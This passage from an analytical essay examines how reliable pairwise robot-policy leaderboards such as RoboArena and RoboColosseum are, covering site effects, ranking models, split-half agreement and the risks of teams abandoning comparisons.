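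A stronger test would leave out one university at a time. Analysts would rank the policies using pairs from the other six universities, then compare both this ranking and the conventional one with the full results at the seventh. The original sessions suit this test because each includes all seven policies, and each university ran about 87 sessions on average. If the gap between two policies' progress scores varies across sessions with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average gap over 87 sessions would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to reveal large differences between sites in how the policies compare, although analysts would have to allow for the different tasks that each university chose.

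Much more data is now available. RoboArena lists releases from August 2025 and February 2026 on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) describes a July 2026 release with 3,883 sessions and 10,783 rollouts. That is close to the 10,826 rollouts expected if the first 612 sessions have seven each and the rest have two. Nobody seems to have published an analysis by institution, so the variance between sites remains unknown.

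### Unfinished comparisons

RoboArena gives a team one credit for each comparison it runs, which the team can use to have others test its own policy. This spreads the work, but it also means competitors supply the data. In June 2026, Pertsch (2026), one of the maintainers, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and steps to protect the benchmark in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some volunteer teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons.

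Unfinished comparisons do little harm unless they are related to the outcome. Suppose two equally good policies meet 100 times and each wins 50. If one policy's team abandons 17 of its losses, its record becomes 50 wins and 33 losses, which is worth about 70 Elo points. Blinding should prevent this kind of selection, but a team that hosts its own policy could check its server's activity to see when an operator is running it. Organisers could reduce the risk by never assigning teams their own policies and by publishing how many comparisons each team abandons.

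Errors in the leaderboard can also spread to other evaluations. *RoboWorld* (2026), which evaluates policies in a neural simulator, uses the RoboArena scores of eight policies as its real-world reference. Its scores correlate with RoboArena's at 0.99 using one AI judge and 0.94 using another. If the leaderboard is biased, a simulator that matches it closely will have the same bias.

### RoboColosseum's paid operators and difficulty ratings

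Nguyen and colleagues compare policies in pairs in RoboColosseum's Open Track, where policies get no training for the task at hand. They employ up to 30 full-time operators instead of relying on volunteers. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, libraries, food courts, homes and factories.

The eight policies compared were five vision-language-action models and three general AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general models take camera images as input and command one movement at a time. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101 and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM. Of 901 comparisons between the two kinds of model, the general model made more progress in 394, the vision-language-action model in 265,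 and the rest were ties.

Operators don't see the models' names, but in those 901 comparisons they can probably still recognize a general model by the robot's slow, separate movements. The model has to wait for a reply from its provider's server before each one.

RoboColosseum's ranking model builds on the same idea as RoboArena's but uses each policy's success or failure. The probability that policy p succeeds on task t is σ(θ_p − β_t), where β_t is the task's difficulty. Psychologists call this a Rasch model and use it to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The model assumes that tasks with a higher rating on the operators' 1-to-10 scale are harder on average, then adjusts each task's difficulty to fit the results. If both policies fail a task that the operator rated 3, the task's estimated difficulty rises above the average for that rating.

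The ratings let the model learn from comparisons in which both policies fail, but they also reintroduce site effects. When both policies fail, the model lowers its estimate of their abilities somewhat, because other policies succeeded on tasks with the same rating. If a badly placed camera caused the failures, policies that ran at that site more often than others will have their abilities estimated too low. Spreading policies evenly over the sites limits this error.

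A matchmaking program decides which policies meet. It favours pairs for which one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty most, with a probability proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where V is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of times it has met. If V is the same for two pairs, one that has met four times is about 100 times as likely to come up next as one that has met 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues report that matchmaking reached 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000.

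### Splitting the sites in half

To test whether the ranking depends on the choice of sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites at random into two halves. For each half, they ranked the policies using only the comparisons from that half's sites, then counted how many pairs of policies came out in the same order in both rankings.

| Embodiment | Average agreement on the order of two policies | Rank correlation |
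|---|---|---|
| Franka and Bimanual-YAM | About 85% | 0.82 |
| SO-101 | 59% | 0.30 |

Eight policies form 28 pairs. The halves agreed on about 24 of them for the Franka and Bimanual-YAM, but on only 16 or 17 for the SO-101. Two random rankings would agree on 14 on average.

Rankings from all the sites should be more stable than rankings from half of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which exam designers use to predict the reliability of a longer test, estimates the correlation between rankings from two full-sized networks of sites as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. This gives roughly 0.90 for the Franka and Bimanual-YAM and 0.46 for the SO-101. The SO-101 ranking is therefore a poor guide to the ranking another set of sites would produce.

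The SO-101 halves may disagree because hand-assembled arms differ from site to site, or because the policies are so close in ability that luck decides their order. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues could do so by splitting each site's comparisons at random, so that both halves include every site. If those halves also agreed on about 59% of pairs, luck would be the likely cause, whereas 85% agreement would suggest that differences between sites were responsible.

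Even the 85% may overstate how well independent labs would agree. One organisation trained and paid the operators, and with 30 operators for 124 sites, many probably worked in both halves. The SO-101 and Bimanual-YAM also travel on trolleys, so the same robot may have been used at several sites. To the extent that the halves shared operators and robots, the test compares rooms and tasks more than stations and operators.

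Task and site effects are also impossible to separate, because the 5,699 comparisons used 5,699 different tasks. If policies do badly in a particular library, the cause may be poor light or an operator who invents hard tasks. Difficulty ratings can't resolve this, because the same operator supplies them. If operators repeated 20 set tasks at every site, analysts could estimate the two effects separately.

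In RoboColosseum, rankings from random sets of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of policy pairs, and reaching 95% took about 4,800 comparisons. Each random set draws on nearly all the sites, so these results show how much chance still affects the ranking, but not whether new sites would change it. The agreement is also partly automatic, since 4,800 comparisons are more than four fifths of the data behind the full ranking.

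The finding of weak agreement between embodiments comes from RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, in which five policies train on demonstrations of set tasks. The table ranks them by average progress.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | Unitree G1 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
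| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 to 1. If S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their average, m the number of rankings and n the number of policies, then

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

Here S is 38, so W is 456/1,920, or 0.24. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the embodiments' rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Without the G1 humanoid, on which no policy completed a task, W would be 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings.

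This provides little evidence about agreement between sites, because the robot, tasks and locations all changed together. Each embodiment had its own five tasks and its own locations, with all the Franka tasks in one office in Shenzhen and the humanoid's tasks in Malaysian homes.

### The six questions for pairwise benchmarks

None of the three benchmarks estimates the variance between sites. Their answers to four of the other questions differ.

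| Question | RB2 | RoboArena | RoboColosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a common reference policy run at every site? | Same five methods, retrained | All seven policies in every session of the 2025 study | Shared policies, but no fixed reference |
| Are policies randomised and blinded? | Neither reported | Random, blinded pairs | Blinded pairs chosen by matchmaking; general AI models easy to recognise |
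| Are stations and operators checked first? | Rules for the workspace only | Safety tests for policies, not sites | Standard hardware and paid operators; no entry test reported |
| Are there rules for stops, faults and exclusions? | Fixed scoring rules | Time limits; stalled sessions cancelled | Time limits; safety stops count as failures |

None of the benchmarks reports uncertainty that covers the choice of sites. RB2's significance tests apply to rollouts within a lab. RoboColosseum gives 95% intervals for its ratings, but its model has no term for sites. If the eight policies took part equally often, each would appear in about 11 comparisons per site. If the site also accounted for 5% of the variation in a policy's results against its rivals, the variance of the policy's rating would be about 1.5 times what the model assumes, and the interval should be almost a quarter wider.

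With 124 sites, analysts can fairly easily include differences between sites in the uncertainty of the ratings. They can draw sites at random with replacement, refit the ranking to all the comparisons from the sites drawn, and repeat this many times. The spread of each policy's ratings across the repeats then measures that uncertainty. The seven universities in the original RoboArena study are too few for this to work well.

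All three benchmarks could also add proficiency tests, in which each site compares two reference policies with a known performance gap. If a site measured a different gap, that would suggest its conditions affect the two policies differently. A fault that lowers both policies' success rates equally would leave the gap unchanged, so only the success rates themselves, measured on a set task, would reveal it.

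### From a ranking to a success rate

Because site effects cancel within pairs, a ranking doesn't show how often a policy will succeed at a new site. In RoboColosseum's Open Track, MolmoAct2 was the best of the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories. It would be expected to win 58% to 77% of comparisons against an average competitor, counting a tie as half a win, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks.

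A new site can estimate policy A's success rate on its own tasks by running policy B instead. Suppose A leads B by 1 log-odds unit in the ranking, and B succeeds in 12 of 100 rollouts at the site. Adding A's lead to B's log-odds gives a predicted success rate of 27% for A. Random variation in B's rollouts alone puts the range for this prediction at about 17% to 40%. If A's lead also varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.6, the range widens to about 9% to 58%. With a range that wide, the site would do better to test A directly.

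Changes in training can also change a ranking. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last among the five vision-language-action models in the Open Track but first in the Fine-tune Track. The tracks used different tasks and separately trained versions of each model, so the Open Track ranking isn't a reliable guide for a lab choosing a policy to fine-tune.

### When sites test different policies

Few sites can run every policy on a long leaderboard. In the earlier example, A beat B in 75% of comparisons and B beat C in 60%, which implied that A would beat C 82% of the time. Suppose that one group of sites supplied all the comparisons of A with B, and another group supplied all those of B with C. If B's log-odds of winning are 0.7 lower at the first group than elsewhere, A's estimated lead over B is 0.7 too large. A would then beat C only 69% of the time at the second group. The error would not show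 up in the data, because no site compared A with C directly.

Sites that have no policy in common cause a worse problem. If some sites compare only A with B and others only C with D, adding 5 to the abilities of both C and D would leave every predicted result unchanged. The data therefore don't show whether A is better than C. Ranking software may still rank all four policies. RoboArena's model includes a penalty that pulls abilities towards zero, which would place both pairs around the same average even if C and D were far better.

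RoboColosseum's difficulty ratings could make the two groups comparable, but only if a task rated 5 is equally hard in both. If C and D ran in worse light, or their operators rated tasks more leniently, that difference would appear in the model's estimates as a difference in ability. RoboColosseum's own comparisons are less affected because policies on the same embodiment are compared directly with one another.

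Links can also disappear over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a pairwise leaderboard for language models, withdrew many models without announcing it, and that this made its rankings less reliable. Robot leaderboards face the same risk when a team shuts down the server that hosts its policy, because later policies can no longer be compared directly with it. Organisers can keep the links by hosting a few reference policies themselves and running them regularly at every site.
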